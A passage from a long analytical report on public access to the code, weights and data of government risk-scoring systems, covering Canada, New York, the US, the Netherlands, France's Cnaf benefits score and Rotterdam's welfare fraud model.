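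The amended directive, which took effect on 24 June 2025, no longer contains the duty. *Directive* (Mabkhout, 2026) cites the new clause 6.2.6, which covers the government's right to inspect and test vendors' software, a right that previously appeared under another number. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists greater transparency among the main improvements of the 2025 revision but does not mention the deletion. Older systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the new text, according to *SCITUS* (Etemad, 2026).

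It is hard to tell how much code departments released in the six years the clause was in force. The directive required them to report on their systems' effectiveness but not to list the code they had published, and the Secretariat gave no figure when it explained the deletion. The Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, an early draft of the guidance, would have created a better record by requiring departments to put all source code on a public exchange, get a review board's approval for any exception, and publish the justification.

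There is reason to suspect that departments released little source code. As Mabkhout points out, the directive gives people affected by a decision no concrete remedy, and any consequences for a department are internal to the government. Departments were also slow to meet the simpler obligation to publish impact assessments, and had published only 32 by 2026. A right of access like the French or Spanish one involves a slow, tiresome procedure, but an outsider can at least start it.

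### New York's bill and the federal code-sharing rules

In August 2017 James Vacca, a member of the New York City Council, introduced a bill that went further than any of these laws. It applied to agencies that used automated systems to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. The bill would have required them to publish the source code on their websites and to let members of the public submit their own data to a system and see the result.

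The second half was more useful for learned systems. Testing two invented households, one that had moved and one that had not, would have distinguished town A's decision rule from town B's without anyone seeing the weights. In a system with hundreds of inputs, a claimant could enter her own details, change one at a time and see how the score changed. Such tests would not have exposed town C's mistake.

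City officials objected to the bill at a hearing that October. They worried about security and people gaming the systems, and some of the software belonged to vendors who regarded it as a trade secret. The Council then replaced both duties with a task force, to be appointed by the mayor, that would recommend how the city should handle such systems. The revised bill became Local Law 49 in January 2018. It did not require any disclosure that would reveal proprietary information, interfere with law enforcement or endanger public safety.

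The task force worked for about 18 months. Some of its members complained publicly that the city would not give them even a list of the systems in use, so they could discuss automated decisions only in the abstract. The task force's November 2019 report recommended a central office and better public information. The mayor created a post to oversee the city's algorithms, and a 2022 law requires agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use. The city did not bring back the duty to publish code or the right to test a system.

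Official reluctance was only part of the reason. The original bill was one page long and made no allowance for programs such as one that decides where to send fire inspectors. But not all the objections to publishing code apply to testing. A vendor can keep its code secret while the public sends in cases, and an agency can limit the number of queries or require users to register. The Council could have compromised by requiring only testing, from which New Yorkers would have learned more than from the code, but it dropped testing along with the rest.

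The US federal government has rules on sharing code, but they were written to stop agencies paying twice for the same software. The Federal Source Code Policy, a 2016 memorandum from the White House budget office, required agencies to share custom-developed code with each other and, in a three-year pilot, to release at least 20 percent of new custom code as open source. An agency could meet the target with mapping tools and website templates, without publishing any code that makes decisions about people.

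The SHARE IT Act of December 2024 made it a legal requirement for agencies to share custom-developed code with one another, with exceptions that include classified code and national security systems. The Act entitles the public only to metadata, such as basic information about the contract under which a program was written, so citizens can find out that a program exists but can't read its code.

One federal document did address the gap between code and model. In M-24-10, a March 2024 memorandum on agencies' use of AI, the budget office told agencies to share custom-developed code "including models and model weights", which the Canadian definition had missed, and to release it publicly. There were broad exceptions, however, for matters such as privacy, security, contractual obligations and risks to an agency's work, and the memorandum that replaced M-24-10 in April 2025 emphasizes sharing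 within the government.

### Security, trade secrets and gaming

These rules all have exemptions, which affect the parts of a learned system very differently. French authorities, for example, may withhold a document if its release would harm public security, the safety of individuals, the security of the state's information systems, or the detection and prevention of offences. French law also protects business secrets. Public security matters enough in practice that CADA gave it a chapter in its 2025 report.

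In the BOSCO case, the Spanish ministry argued that publishing source code would help hackers. This concern applies mainly to code, since weights contain no passwords and open no connections to a tax database. Even for code, the argument is weaker than it looks. Attackers can find flaws in programs they cannot read, and an authority can remove the lines that handle logins and databases before it releases the rest. But publication doesn't guarantee that well-meaning readers will find the flaws first, as the Heartbleed bug showed.

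Concerns about gaming apply to weights and thresholds. A benefit cheat learns almost nothing from the five lines of the town's program, but he could use the value of w₁ to decide whether to report his change of address. The danger is greatest for facts that claimants report themselves and the office cannot easily verify, and slight for characteristics such as age, which people can't change and the state already has on record. An authority that applied this exemption carefully would withhold a few coefficients, but withholding the whole model is easier.

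Trade secrets can cover everything a vendor supplies. Canada's clause excluded licensed software from the start, and Local Law 49 protected proprietary information in general terms. A government can deal with this by insisting on the right to publish when it buys a system, but it has little leverage afterwards.

The exemptions tend to leave the training code as the easiest part to release. Personal data rules prevent the release of past cases, and authorities withhold the weights on the grounds that people could use them to game the system. An authority can then comply with a source code law by publishing only the training code, which would look the same whomever the system selected.

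### The Netherlands

The Dutch Open Government Act, in force since May 2022, has no special provision for source code. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) cites the Act as a binding legal basis for public access to government information, including information on algorithmic decision-making systems. The Act covers documents, which it defines to include any set of recorded data connected with an authority's public task, and this definition fits model files as well as programs.

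Requests for source code have produced uneven results. In 2023 the Dutch government released the code of the app for DigiD, the login residents use for public services, with some parts removed for security. The app only checks users' identities and is not used to make decisions about them. Rotterdam eventually gave journalists both the code and the trained model for its welfare score, which is more than the French or Canadian rules on source code clearly require.

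The state disclosed far less about SyRI, a system that combined records from several authorities to look for possible benefit and tax fraud, mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. It refused to release the risk model or the indicators, arguing that people might adapt their behaviour. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind the system, partly because, without this information, neither the court nor the people affected could check how the system reached its results or whether it discriminated.

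In 2017 the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, ruled on AERIUS, a program that officials used in granting permits. The program calculates how much nitrogen a farm or road would deposit on protected nature areas. The court held that the authorities had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind it in full, in good time and without waiting for a request, because people who wanted to contest a permit would otherwise face a black box. The ruling does not use the word "code". AERIUS is a calculation model with rules written by experts, but the court's wording would also suit a learned system. Applied to town C, it would require the office to disclose that it had checked movers only after a tip-off.

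## The French family benefits score: published code that contains its coefficients

In January 2026 Cnaf, the French family benefits fund, published online the programs that calculate its risk score. The programs contain the learned model's weights, so anyone who also has a household's file can calculate that household's score. Town A would have done the same if it had typed −2.20 and +1.79 into its program instead of calling `fit_logistic`. The Cnaf case is the strongest evidence against the claim that published code reveals little about a learned system.

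The score's opponents have used the published coefficients against the fund in court. But they had to learn from other documents which groups the score ranks highest and how closely inspectors follow the ranking.

### From blacked-out names to four programs

La Quadrature du Net (2022), a French digital rights association, asked Cnaf for details of the score and all its earlier versions. It also asked how long Cnaf keeps a score, which companies had helped develop the scoring system, and what the working groups behind it had discussed. According to the association's *Scoring of welfare beneficiaries*, Cnaf's main objection was that fraudsters who knew the criteria could put together files to get around them.

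Cnaf first sent code with nearly all the variable names blacked out. Such code is almost useless even if its coefficients are intact, because a reader can't tell whether a large coefficient applies to income or to a child's age. With CADA's backing, the association eventually obtained readable code for two retired models, used from 2010 to 2014 and from 2014 to 2018. Six variable names were still hidden in the first and three in the second.

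The published code included the models' weights, so the association could calculate scores for five invented families with two children each, filling in about thirty variables per family. The well-off family scored far lower than a couple on the minimum income benefit or a family with a disabled worker. The models also gave single parents higher scores, apparently without any input for single parenthood. One input was the total months that the heads of a household had worked in the past year, which can reach 24 for a couple but only 12 for a single parent. The association had to guess many of the other values, so its exact scores mean little.

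Cnaf refused to release the code of the next model, which it used from late 2019 until the end of 2025. On 15 January 2026 it published four programs for that model's successor and an explanatory note. The first program scores the months before the state began filling in claimants' income declarations. The second looks for claimants who corrected the amounts filled in for them, the third scores the months since the change, and the fourth combines the two scores. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a brief of 30 January 2026 in the case against the score, the first and third programs contain the coefficients. In the brief, the association also complains that five days after publication Cnaf was still defending the secrecy of its current code in court, without mentioning that it had released a new version.

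None of the four programs fits a model to data, so outsiders can apply Cnaf's rule but cannot re-derive it from the 12,000 checked files. A source code law is more likely to yield training code without a model, which would have been much less useful.

### Working out a score

Cnaf needs two sets of coefficients because a check looks back over two years, and the mistakes that claimants make changed during that time. Since March 2025, or October 2024 in five départements, the state has filled in the quarterly income declarations for the wage supplement and the minimum income benefit with data from employers and social security bodies. Model 1 covers the months before the change and has 17 inputs. Model 2 covers the months since and has 11. The final score is an average weighted by months. For a typical household scored at the start of January 2026, 14 of the past 24 months fell before the change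 and 10 after it, so

score = (14 × s₁ + 10 × s₂) / 24,

where s₁ and s₂ are the scores from the two models. Model 1 will drop out in March 2027.

Cnaf fitted both models to the same randomly selected files, which inspectors had checked, so it avoided the mistake of town C. But the files cover October 2021 to March 2023, before anyone had a prefilled declaration. To fit Model 2, Cnaf used payroll data to cancel out the income errors that prefilling should prevent. The model's coefficients are therefore partly a forecast of the mistakes people will make under the new system, and readers can't tell this from the coefficients alone.

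Suppose that one partner in a couple has no job and a child over 19 lives at home. Over the past year the couple received more than 1,400 euros a month in benefits on average, including more than 250 euros of wage supplement. Cnaf gives these figures for Model 1:

| Situation | Odds ratio | Share of sampled files | Files in this situation with a target overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner without a job | 1.3 | 8% | 29% |
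| Child over 19 at home | 1.5 | 6% | 32% |
| Benefits above 1,400 euros a month | 1.9 | 5% | 33% |
| Wage supplement above 250 euros a month | 2.7 | 7% | 42% |

The four ratios multiply to 10.0. If the couple's other inputs are all at their reference levels, which have a ratio of 1, their odds of a target overpayment are ten times those of a household at the reference level for every input.

Converting this into a probability requires the starting value w₀, which Cnaf's note omits. If the reference household has a 5 percent chance of a target overpayment, its odds are 1 to 19. The couple's odds are ten times as high, 10 to 19, which is a probability of about 34 percent. The 5 percent figure seems reasonable because the rate was 10 percent among files with less than 200 euros of benefits a month and 7 percent among files without quarterly income declarations, and the reference household belongs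 to both groups. If its chance were 3 percent, the couple's would be 24 percent, and if it were 10 percent, theirs would be 53 percent.

The real figure is probably higher because of an input that Cnaf names after child support. In its summary diagram, the fund lists the presence of child support as raising the risk. But in the detailed table, the odds ratio is 1.9 both for people who declare child support and for people who declare that they receive none. Only households to which the question doesn't apply get a ratio of 1. The question is part of the quarterly income declaration, so the input seems to identify everyone who files one, including people on the wage supplement. If so, the couple's odds are 19 times the reference level, and their probability is 50 percent under the same 5 percent assumption.

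In its article on the old models, La Quadrature du Net had warned that Cnaf could stop naming poverty benefits in its formula, use quarterly declarations instead and still select much the same people. The new model is not evidence that Cnaf did this, because it also openly uses the amounts of both benefits. Still, a reader with only the list of inputs would have misunderstood this one.

Cnaf itself makes the ratios easy to misread by sometimes labelling them "risk multipliers". In a note to its table for the previous model, it treats a ratio of 1.6 as making an overpayment 1.6 times as probable. The error is slight for one small factor, but for the couple it would raise the probability of an overpayment from 5 percent to 95 percent instead of 50.

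One of the two largest odds ratios in Model 2, 2.9, applies to claimants who corrected their prefilled income downwards in at least two declarations, by an average of more than 150 euros a month. It applies only if a specialist unit has not verified the corrections. According to Cnaf's *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025), the minutes of its ethics committee for 6 October 2025, such corrections are rare and mostly wrong. The fund conceded at the same meeting that the payroll data can also contain errors, usually because information arrives late. The model may therefore nearly triple the odds for a claimant who rightly corrects her employer's figures.

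This input also partly supports the fund's earlier worry about fraudsters, because a dishonest claimant now knows to stay below 150 euros. The ratios for benefit amounts are harder to exploit, since few people would give up 250 euros a month to lower their score.

The code added a few details to the note. The note gives no minimum age for the two odds ratios that concern children who are students or have no activity, but La Quadrature du Net found in the first program that these children must be over 16. Parents of teenagers need that age to know whether the input applies to them. For most other purposes, a reader could have learned as much from the table of odds ratios. The programs were valuable mainly because they let outsiders check the table against the formula, assuming that Cnaf runs the code it published.

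### Who ends up at the top of the list

A single odds ratio can mislead because real families seldom differ in only one input. Model 1 has an odds ratio of 0.8 for households that receive more than 525 euros a month in family allowances, a payment for people with several children. Taken alone, this lowers their score. Yet 29 percent of their files contained a target overpayment, compared with 19 percent of the files of households with no family allowances. Large families often receive other benefits, which raise the score. To find out how a group fares overall, someone has to run the model on real households and count the results.

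In a study dated October 2025, Cnaf's statisticians compared the households with the highest 5 percent of scores to all claimant households, for the previous model and for both parts of the new one. Single parents, especially single women, were over-represented among the highest scores, as were households with children, unemployed people and recipients of means-tested benefits. Couples in which one or both partners were foreign were also over-represented, as were households with a partner from outside the European Union. The new model has no input for sex, nationality or single parenthood.

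In the note published with the code, Cnaf says it examined over-representation and concludes that its criteria are justified, but it gives no figures. The study of over-representation became public after Cnaf sent it to its ethics committee, which includes members of some of the organizations suing Cnaf, and they submitted it to the court.

The most detailed figures are on single parents and come from the minutes of a working group, Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025). A long and large overpayment was found in 31 percent of single parents' files, compared with 18 percent of all files, and single parents were 27 percent of the households with such an overpayment. These numbers imply that they are about 16 percent of all claimant households. But they made up 43 percent of the top 5 percent of scores in Model 1, 40 percent in Model 2, and 49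 percent of the top 1 percent in the previous model.

A model does not have to exaggerate anyone's risk to produce such a concentration. Offices check only the households ranked highest, and a group with a moderately higher average risk can be much more common among them than it is overall. The group's share of checks therefore also depends on how many checks the offices carry out, and so on staffing. The working group expected single parents to account for about half of the checked households if inspectors checked 138,000 files, or 1 percent of the total, and for 40 to 43 percent if they checked 690,000. In 2024 inspectors checked 166,000 files, close to the smaller of those two numbers.

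Comparing the new coefficients with the old ones is even more misleading. The previous model, which Cnaf calls the 2018 model, had a ratio of 1.7 for single-parent families and 1.6 for claimants from outside the European Union. According to Cnaf's table, a legal dispute in the past year had a ratio of 3.3, and living in an area with many low-income claimants also raised the score. The fund dropped all these inputs from the new model. Single parents' share of the top 5 percent was 43 percent in the 2018 model and is the same in Model 1, though a reader with both sets of coefficients would probably conclude that the new model affects them much less. The October minutes also record no great difference between the two models for most of the groups studied, which Cnaf attributed to the general design of the benefits not having changed.

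La Quadrature du Net had given a reason to expect this before the new model existed. Most overpayments result from honest mistakes on complicated benefits, and poor people depend on those benefits most. The association argued that any model that predicts overpayments well will therefore select poor people, and that debating individual inputs is a distraction. The figures for single parents support this argument. But the association goes too far when it says that no version of the score could avoid targeting the most disadvantaged. According to Cnaf, the new model selects households with no income less often than those with small, variable incomes. Random checks, or checks on whoever receives the most money, would select households with no income more often than the model does.

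The working group raised the example of targeting overpayments of at least 1,000 euros instead of 600. Cnaf replied that it could not measure the effect without building a new model, which it considered too much work. Outsiders who have the four programs can't measure it either, because they would need the 12,000 checked files. Inflation has reduced the value of 600 euros since 2018, so the unchanged target now includes smaller overpayments in real terms.

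### The case before the Conseil d'État

In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organizations, including Amnesty International France, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn the fund's refusal to abandon the score. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) announced that ten more organizations had joined the case. In it, the coalition welcomed the release of the code but said that "transparency alone is not enough".

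Part of the dispute is about whether the score counts as an automated decision. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision. Cnaf replies that its inspectors choose whom to check. As evidence, it submitted a table in which 37 percent of households with a score of 0.9 or more had not been checked after twelve months.

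La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique*, a brief of December 2025, uses the same table against the fund. Inspectors had checked 28 percent of households with scores between 0.6 and 0.7, and 54, 60 and 63 percent in the next three bands. The organizations also object that the table merges all local offices, although each stops at a different point on its list. They have better evidence in the November minutes of the fund's own working group, according to which inspectors check almost all households in the top 1 percent of scores. This can be consistent with the 63 percent figure for scores above 0.9. That band may contain more than the top 1 percent of households, and a recent check normally exempts a household from another for at least a year. The score seems close to decisive at the very top of the list, and less so further down.

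The organizations also argue that if the score had no significant effect on who gets checked, Cnaf would have no good reason to process the data of millions of households to calculate it, and the processing would therefore be unlawful. This argument seems hard to answer, although it leaves open whether an inspector's freedom to depart from the list is enough to satisfy the law.

Cnaf also says that a check only requires people to answer an inspector's questions. France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseure des droits, rejected this in an opinion of 3 October 2025, calling checks intrusive, worrying and potentially stigmatizing. A study Cnaf commissioned from the sociologist Vincent Dubois found that inspectors tend to presume fraud when the score has selected someone. In 2024, only 7 percent of checks triggered by a score ended in a finding of fraud.

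The other part of the dispute is the organizations' claim that the score discriminates indirectly, meaning that it disadvantages protected groups even where it does not use the protected characteristic. Their main evidence is Cnaf's own October 2025 study, which Cnaf told the court was not reliable or significant enough to prove this. The organizations answer that the study covered all claimants in 2024, so its results cannot be due to an unlucky sample, and that inspectors check about 2 percent of households, nearly all of them within the top 5 percent that the study describes. They still have to assume that groups over-represented in the top 5 percent are also over-represented among the people inspectors check. Under the 2018 model, most groups made up about the same share of both. For the new model, Cnaf was still planning to collect the figures in early 2026.

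Over-representation alone would not settle the matter, because Cnaf may still be able to justify it. The fund argues that low-income households inevitably score higher because the benefits most prone to error are means-tested, and that it has to target its checks because its staff is limited. Its opponents reply that this built-in tendency is what they object to. The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. Under French discrimination law, once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to justify its conduct. Cnaf says this rule does not apply here, apparently because no identified victim has brought the case.

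The ombudsman sided with the organizations on this point. She accepted that managing public money well and fighting fraud are legitimate aims, but found that Cnaf had not given enough information to show that checking some protected groups more often was a necessary and appropriate way to pursue those aims. This is a weaker finding than that the score discriminates. She gave her opinion three days before Cnaf presented its study to the ethics committee.

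The published coefficients matter most for the claim of direct discrimination. In its January 2026 brief, the La Quadrature du Net coalition examines each one and treats any ratio above 1 for a protected characteristic as less favourable treatment. On this view, the ratio of 1.3 for having a partner without a job points to discrimination by family situation and economic vulnerability, and the ratio of 1.5 for having a child over 19 points to discrimination by family situation. Cnaf answers that it needs these facts to calculate benefits. Its opponents rightly reply that this does not automatically justify using them to choose whom to check.

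Both sides read too much into the number 1, which is simply the ratio assigned to whichever category is chosen as the reference. In the minutes of its working group, Cnaf argues that the input for partners' work does not disadvantage single parents, partly because 98 percent of them fall into its reference category, with a ratio of 1. Couples in which both partners work have a ratio of 0.8. If Cnaf had made them the reference instead, their ratio would be 1 and that of the single parents' category would be 1/0.8, or 1.25. The starting value w₀ would fall to compensate, and every household would keep the same score. Whether a ratio is above or below 1 therefore proves nothing by itself. A court has to decide which households are in a comparable situation and then compare their ratios.

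The organizations are challenging a refusal from September 2024, when the 2018 model was in use. They spent more than a year arguing about a formula that Cnaf would not show them, and were still asking for it at the end of January 2026. The fund has since put the odds ratios online in an undated table, but not the code. The table confirms that the model used nationality and family situation directly, and its ratio for claimants from outside the European Union would have been an obvious figure to cite. Single-parent families had a ratio of 1.7, close to the 1.6 for couples without children and below the 2.3 for people whose partner was absent from the home, so the table singles out lone parents less clearly than one might expect.

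The organizations have asked the court, if it finds the original refusal lawful, to strike down the score from 1 January 2026 because of the new model. They also want it to refer the case to the Court of Justice, whose answer would apply across the European Union. No judgment appears to have followed by early December 2026.

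## What Rotterdam's code, model file and data each revealed

Cnaf's published programs revealed a learned rule because somebody had typed the coefficients into them. Rotterdam's code was the more common kind, which trains a model and saves it in a separate file. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, received the code first and the model file about a year later, and got most of the training data by accident. Because the parts came separately, the case shows fairly well what can be learned from each.

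About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. From 2017 to 2021 the city used its model of 500 boosted trees and 315 inputs to score and rank them all. The consultancy Accenture built the first version. The city took over development in 2018 and trained a new model every year. Inspectors investigated roughly the top 1,000 people each year. They didn't necessarily check the same person two years running, so anyone in the top 10 percent was at risk of investigation. The city also picked some people for investigation at random and others by theme, such as all men in one postcode area. The outcome in the training data covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating, although officials spoke of predicting fraud.

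### The training code and the list of inputs

Rotterdam answered the journalists' first request with the training code, a list of inputs and their relative importance, evaluations of the model's performance, and a handbook for its data scientists. The journalists could carry out only a partial audit with this material, as Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* acknowledged in 2021.

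The list of inputs alone gave critics plenty to object to, including age, sex, neighbourhood, psychological problems and the length of a person's current relationship. About 20 inputs concerned language, and 54 were caseworkers' subjective judgments. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a copy of an article that Lighthouse Reports produced with WIRED, reports that the system turned any caseworker's comment into a 1 and an empty field into a 0. A note that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect on the score as a note praising their ambition. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the algorithm used their comments. A reader can spot this kind of mistake without the weights, because no weights can recover a distinction that the program has already discarded.

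In 2021, before anyone outside the city had the model file, the city's own audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, also warned in *gekleurde technologie* that low literacy could act as a proxy and lead to biased results. It found that nobody could trace how the city had made its ethical choices.

Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, go further and argue that officials could have recognized the model's bias from its categories before using it. They worked from a version of the input list that a city alderman published in August 2021. On its scale, age has an importance of 100, the number of children 10.9, being a woman 9.9 and being married 1.1. From inputs like these and the history of Dutch welfare policy, they conclude that the city considered fraud most likely among migrant women who had become mothers young and had many children.

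The list supports an objection to using sex or language at all, which may be reason enough to stop a system, but it does not support the conclusion about who scored highest. An importance figure measures how much the trees rely on an input, not whether the input raises or lowers the score, so the list could have looked much the same if the model had favoured mothers. It can also understate a characteristic that many inputs share. Spoken Dutch has an importance of only 3.8, well below that of being a woman, but the journalists later found that changing all the inputs on Dutch proficiency together mattered far more than changing a person's sex. The figures aren't in the training code either, so someone has to train the model to get them.

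The code contained a test for bias, which checked whether people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the highest 10 percent of scores. When the journalists asked, the city said it had never run this test on its models, and the data scientists' handbook doesn't mention it. Someone who had only the code might reasonably have assumed that the test had been used. According to the WIRED article, officials ran similar tests instead and found that some groups were over-represented.

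### A year of argument over the model file

The code the journalists searched was missing the file that calculates the scores. Without it, they could not tell how the model scored different groups or what effect a person's sex had. Rotterdam refused to hand the file over, saying fraudsters could use it to game the system.

The Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023), the journalists' own account, calls this argument baseless, mainly because most of the inputs were characteristics that people can hardly change. That reason is convincing for age, which the model relied on most, but less so for the whole list, which also included missed appointments and emails to the city. A cheat would still have had trouble exploiting these, because sending fewer emails could lower one person's score and raise another's.

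The city considered two compromises during the dispute and backed out of both. One was to create artificial training data that the journalists could have used to train a similar model. The other was to let them run tests on the real data, using an isolated computer in a city building, and take away only aggregate results. The second might have served the public nearly as well as the file, with less risk to privacy, but the journalists could not have let others repeat the tests.

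In September 2022 an independent committee heard the journalists' appeal. The chairwoman asked whether the city could send her the model file as a PDF, which suggests that such requests were unfamiliar. A few days later the city agreed to release the file. The journalists credit their informal negotiations with officials for the release, but Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) also mentions the prospect of court action. The journalists had sent more than 100 information requests to authorities across Europe, and no other city gave them as much.

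The model file let the journalists score hypothetical people. They began with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, who ranked 16,815th out of 30,000, where 30,000 is the riskiest place. Changing him to a woman moved the profile up 4,542 places. Adding two children moved it up another 2,134 places, a recent break-up after a long relationship 3,267, and trouble paying bills 1,959. The resulting single mother ranked 28,717th, and only the last change put her in the top 10 percent, which began at 27,000.

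These ranks are estimates, because the journalists never had the city's actual list of scores. Instead, they drew 30,000 random scores from a bell curve with the average and spread that Rotterdam had given them, and placed the invented people among these, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* (Braun and colleagues). The size of each step also depends on the order of the changes. Having two children might have added more or fewer places if the profile had still been a man.

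The journalists' partners put the model online, where anyone could fill in the 315 fields and run it. *Rotterdam risk scores*, a page about this tool, presents one invented person's path through the model as a single sentence with more than a hundred conditions. These include a caseworker's notes of more than 170 words and more than two incoming emails in the past year, and the sentence ends in a score of 0.6661. Every condition comes from the real model, but a reader still can't tell which ones mattered. An independent committee that considered the Rotterdam case concluded in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) that a city can't meaningfully explain a selection made by boosted trees to the person concerned. The committee recommended simpler methods, such as the logistic regression that Cnaf uses.

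### Training data inside a web page

Rotterdam also refused to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead, it sent a web page with a histogram for each input. A histogram shows only how many people fall into each range, such as how many have lived at their address for less than a year. But when the journalists looked at the page's code, they found the individual records behind the charts. Each record described a real person, though it contained no name, phone number or postcode.

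The city confirmed the mistake, reported it to its privacy officer and asked the journalists to delete the data. After consulting privacy experts and media lawyers, the journalists decided to keep it under restricted access until they had published their analysis, and then delete it. They released artificial records for others to use, drawn from a statistical model they had fitted to the distributions of the inputs and the relationships between them.

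The training data described 12,707 people whom the city had investigated, only 52 of whom were under 27. That age group made up about 6.9 percent of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so a representative set of this size would have included about 880. The model file had already shown that young people got higher scores than older people with otherwise identical records. Changing only age could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559. But neither the list of inputs nor the scores of invented people could have shown how few young people the training data included.

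The journalists at WIRED call the sample so small that it was effectively useless. This is fair for people under 27, since the model's score for a 22-year-old was largely extrapolated from data on older people. But it doesn't discredit the whole effect of age, because scores kept falling as people got older, and the data included thousands of older people.

One input recorded a person's language as a number, which was 0 for about half the people in the data. The city said it did not know what 0 meant. People with this code were over-represented among the high scores, so a value the city could not interpret may have affected who got a visit.

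The records did not show how each person had been selected for investigation. Some of the 12,707 were chosen at random, but others came from anonymous tips or themed checks, and the city declined to give details. About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21 percent in a random sample. Town C's mistake was therefore possible here too, for example if most of the women had come from tips and most of the men from random draws. The journalists could not tell whether this had happened, even with the code, the weights and nearly all the inputs.

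### Changing one fact about everyone

The journalists' main experiment tested what the model did with each characteristic. To examine sex, they made two copies of the training data. In one they turned everybody into a man and in the other into a woman, leaving the remaining inputs as they were. They scored both copies and compared how many people in each were flagged, meaning that their score was above a threshold t. They set t at the score that separated the top 10 percent of the original training data from the rest. For women and men, the result is

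ratio = (share of people with f(xᵢ, woman; w) > t) / (share of people with f(xᵢ, man; w) > t),

where xᵢ now stands for the other inputs of person i. Since boosted trees have no odds ratios, the practical way to find a characteristic's typical effect is to change it for many people and count.

To vary some characteristics, the journalists had to change several inputs together because, for example, nobody can have two children and not be a parent. They found more than 130 such rules by studying the source code and the data, so the code was useful even though it did not contain the model.

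| Comparison | How many times as likely to be flagged |
|---|---|
| Poor Dutch, compared with good Dutch | 2.22 |
| Language requirement not met, compared with met 720 days ago | more than 1.5 |
| Women, compared with men | 1.25 |
| Mother with money problems, compared with a man with the opposite characteristics | almost 3 |
| Migrant mother, compared with a single Dutch man | more than 5 |

The last two rows compare whole profiles. The migrant mother profile combines the traits of two invented people, a single mother short of money and a migrant worker who struggles with Dutch and shares a home. When the journalists gave everyone in the data these traits, the model flagged more than 26 percent of them.

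A small difference in average scores can hide a large relative difference in how many people are flagged. Changing a person's sex from man to woman raised the average score by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the share flagged rose from about 9 percent to about 11 percent, because many people had scores just below the threshold.

The journalists also compared real groups without changing anything. Parents in the training data were more than twice as likely to be flagged as people without children. When the journalists made everyone a parent of one child, the model flagged only slightly more people than the usual 10 percent, so most of the difference between real parents and others came from things that tend to go with having children, such as a past relationship. Other characteristics pushed men's scores up, so the gap in average scores between real women and men was only about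 half as large as when the journalists changed nothing but sex. A lawyer needs the altered copies to find out whether the model treats women worse because they are women, while comparing real groups shows which ones inspectors are likely to visit more often.

The journalists needed the model file, but they could have run a version of the experiment without the leaked data. They got mostly similar results when they repeated it on their artificial records, and *How We Did It* describes the real data as helpful but not essential. One exception was that men as a group were slightly more likely than women to be flagged in the artificial data, whereas women were more likely to be flagged in the real data. Changing only a person's sex had an effect in the same direction in both datasets.

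The method has weaknesses. Some of the altered people could hardly exist, such as someone over 60 with a toddler, and the model's scores for them mean little. The training data also had higher scores than the overall welfare population, so the journalists' threshold was too high. When they used an estimate of the city's real threshold and changed everyone into a migrant mother, the model flagged almost half of the people. They found broadly the same patterns at other thresholds, but the exact ratios apply only to their original threshold.

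### Error rates and other gaps

A ratio of 2.22 does not show how often the model was wrong about people with poor Dutch. These people may make more mistakes because the forms are hard to understand, in which case the model had found a real difference. Inspectors may also have checked them more closely in the past. The journalists needed to know which people in the data had broken a rule to compare the false positives in each group. The leaked records did not include these outcomes, and the city refused to supply them.

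Because of the problem in town C, the fairest test would use only people chosen at random. The journalists would therefore have needed to know both the result of each person's investigation and why that person was investigated. These two facts would have added little to a file that already had 315 inputs.

The law may require less evidence when the issue is language. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an independent advisory body, considers it indirect discrimination by origin to select people as high risk because of their language. On that view, the list of inputs already revealed a serious problem for Rotterdam, and the model file showed how serious it was.

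The best evidence on whether the system worked came from the city's own evaluations, which it had released with the code. In these, the model was only 50 percent better at predicting violations than random selection. If random checks find violations in 21 percent of cases, checks based on the score would find them in about 32 percent, and the other 68 percent would fall on people who had done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the evaluation for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh for a method that finds 50 percent more violations, but the gain is small for a system that processed notes on people's mental health and appearance.

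The experiment covered only the model in use in 2020 and 2021. Because Rotterdam trained a new model every year, the 2018 model may have treated the same groups differently. About 70 percent of the inputs had stayed the same since the first version, but the journalists had no earlier model file to test.

Other researchers can now use the published scripts and artificial records, with the same limitation. In *The Mathematical Validation of AI*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Versluis (2025) trained variants of the model and found that small changes to the data or its weighting could considerably alter how often people from vulnerable groups received some of the highest scores. Without real outcomes, Versluis could not determine whether the fairer variants were less accurate.

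Rotterdam accepted the journalists' overall findings, calling them "pertinent, instructive and partly recognizable", and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. In 2021, however, an alderman had said that there was no bias in the algorithm's input or output. The city had changed the selection of inputs four times before it suspended the model in 2021, and it came to regard the language inputs as an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. It defended the purpose of the checks, arguing that mistakes in people's benefits harm them more the longer they go unnoticed. In January 2023, Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023) described a replacement in its pilot phase. Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients* reports that the city later abandoned this replacement because it could not rule out bias.

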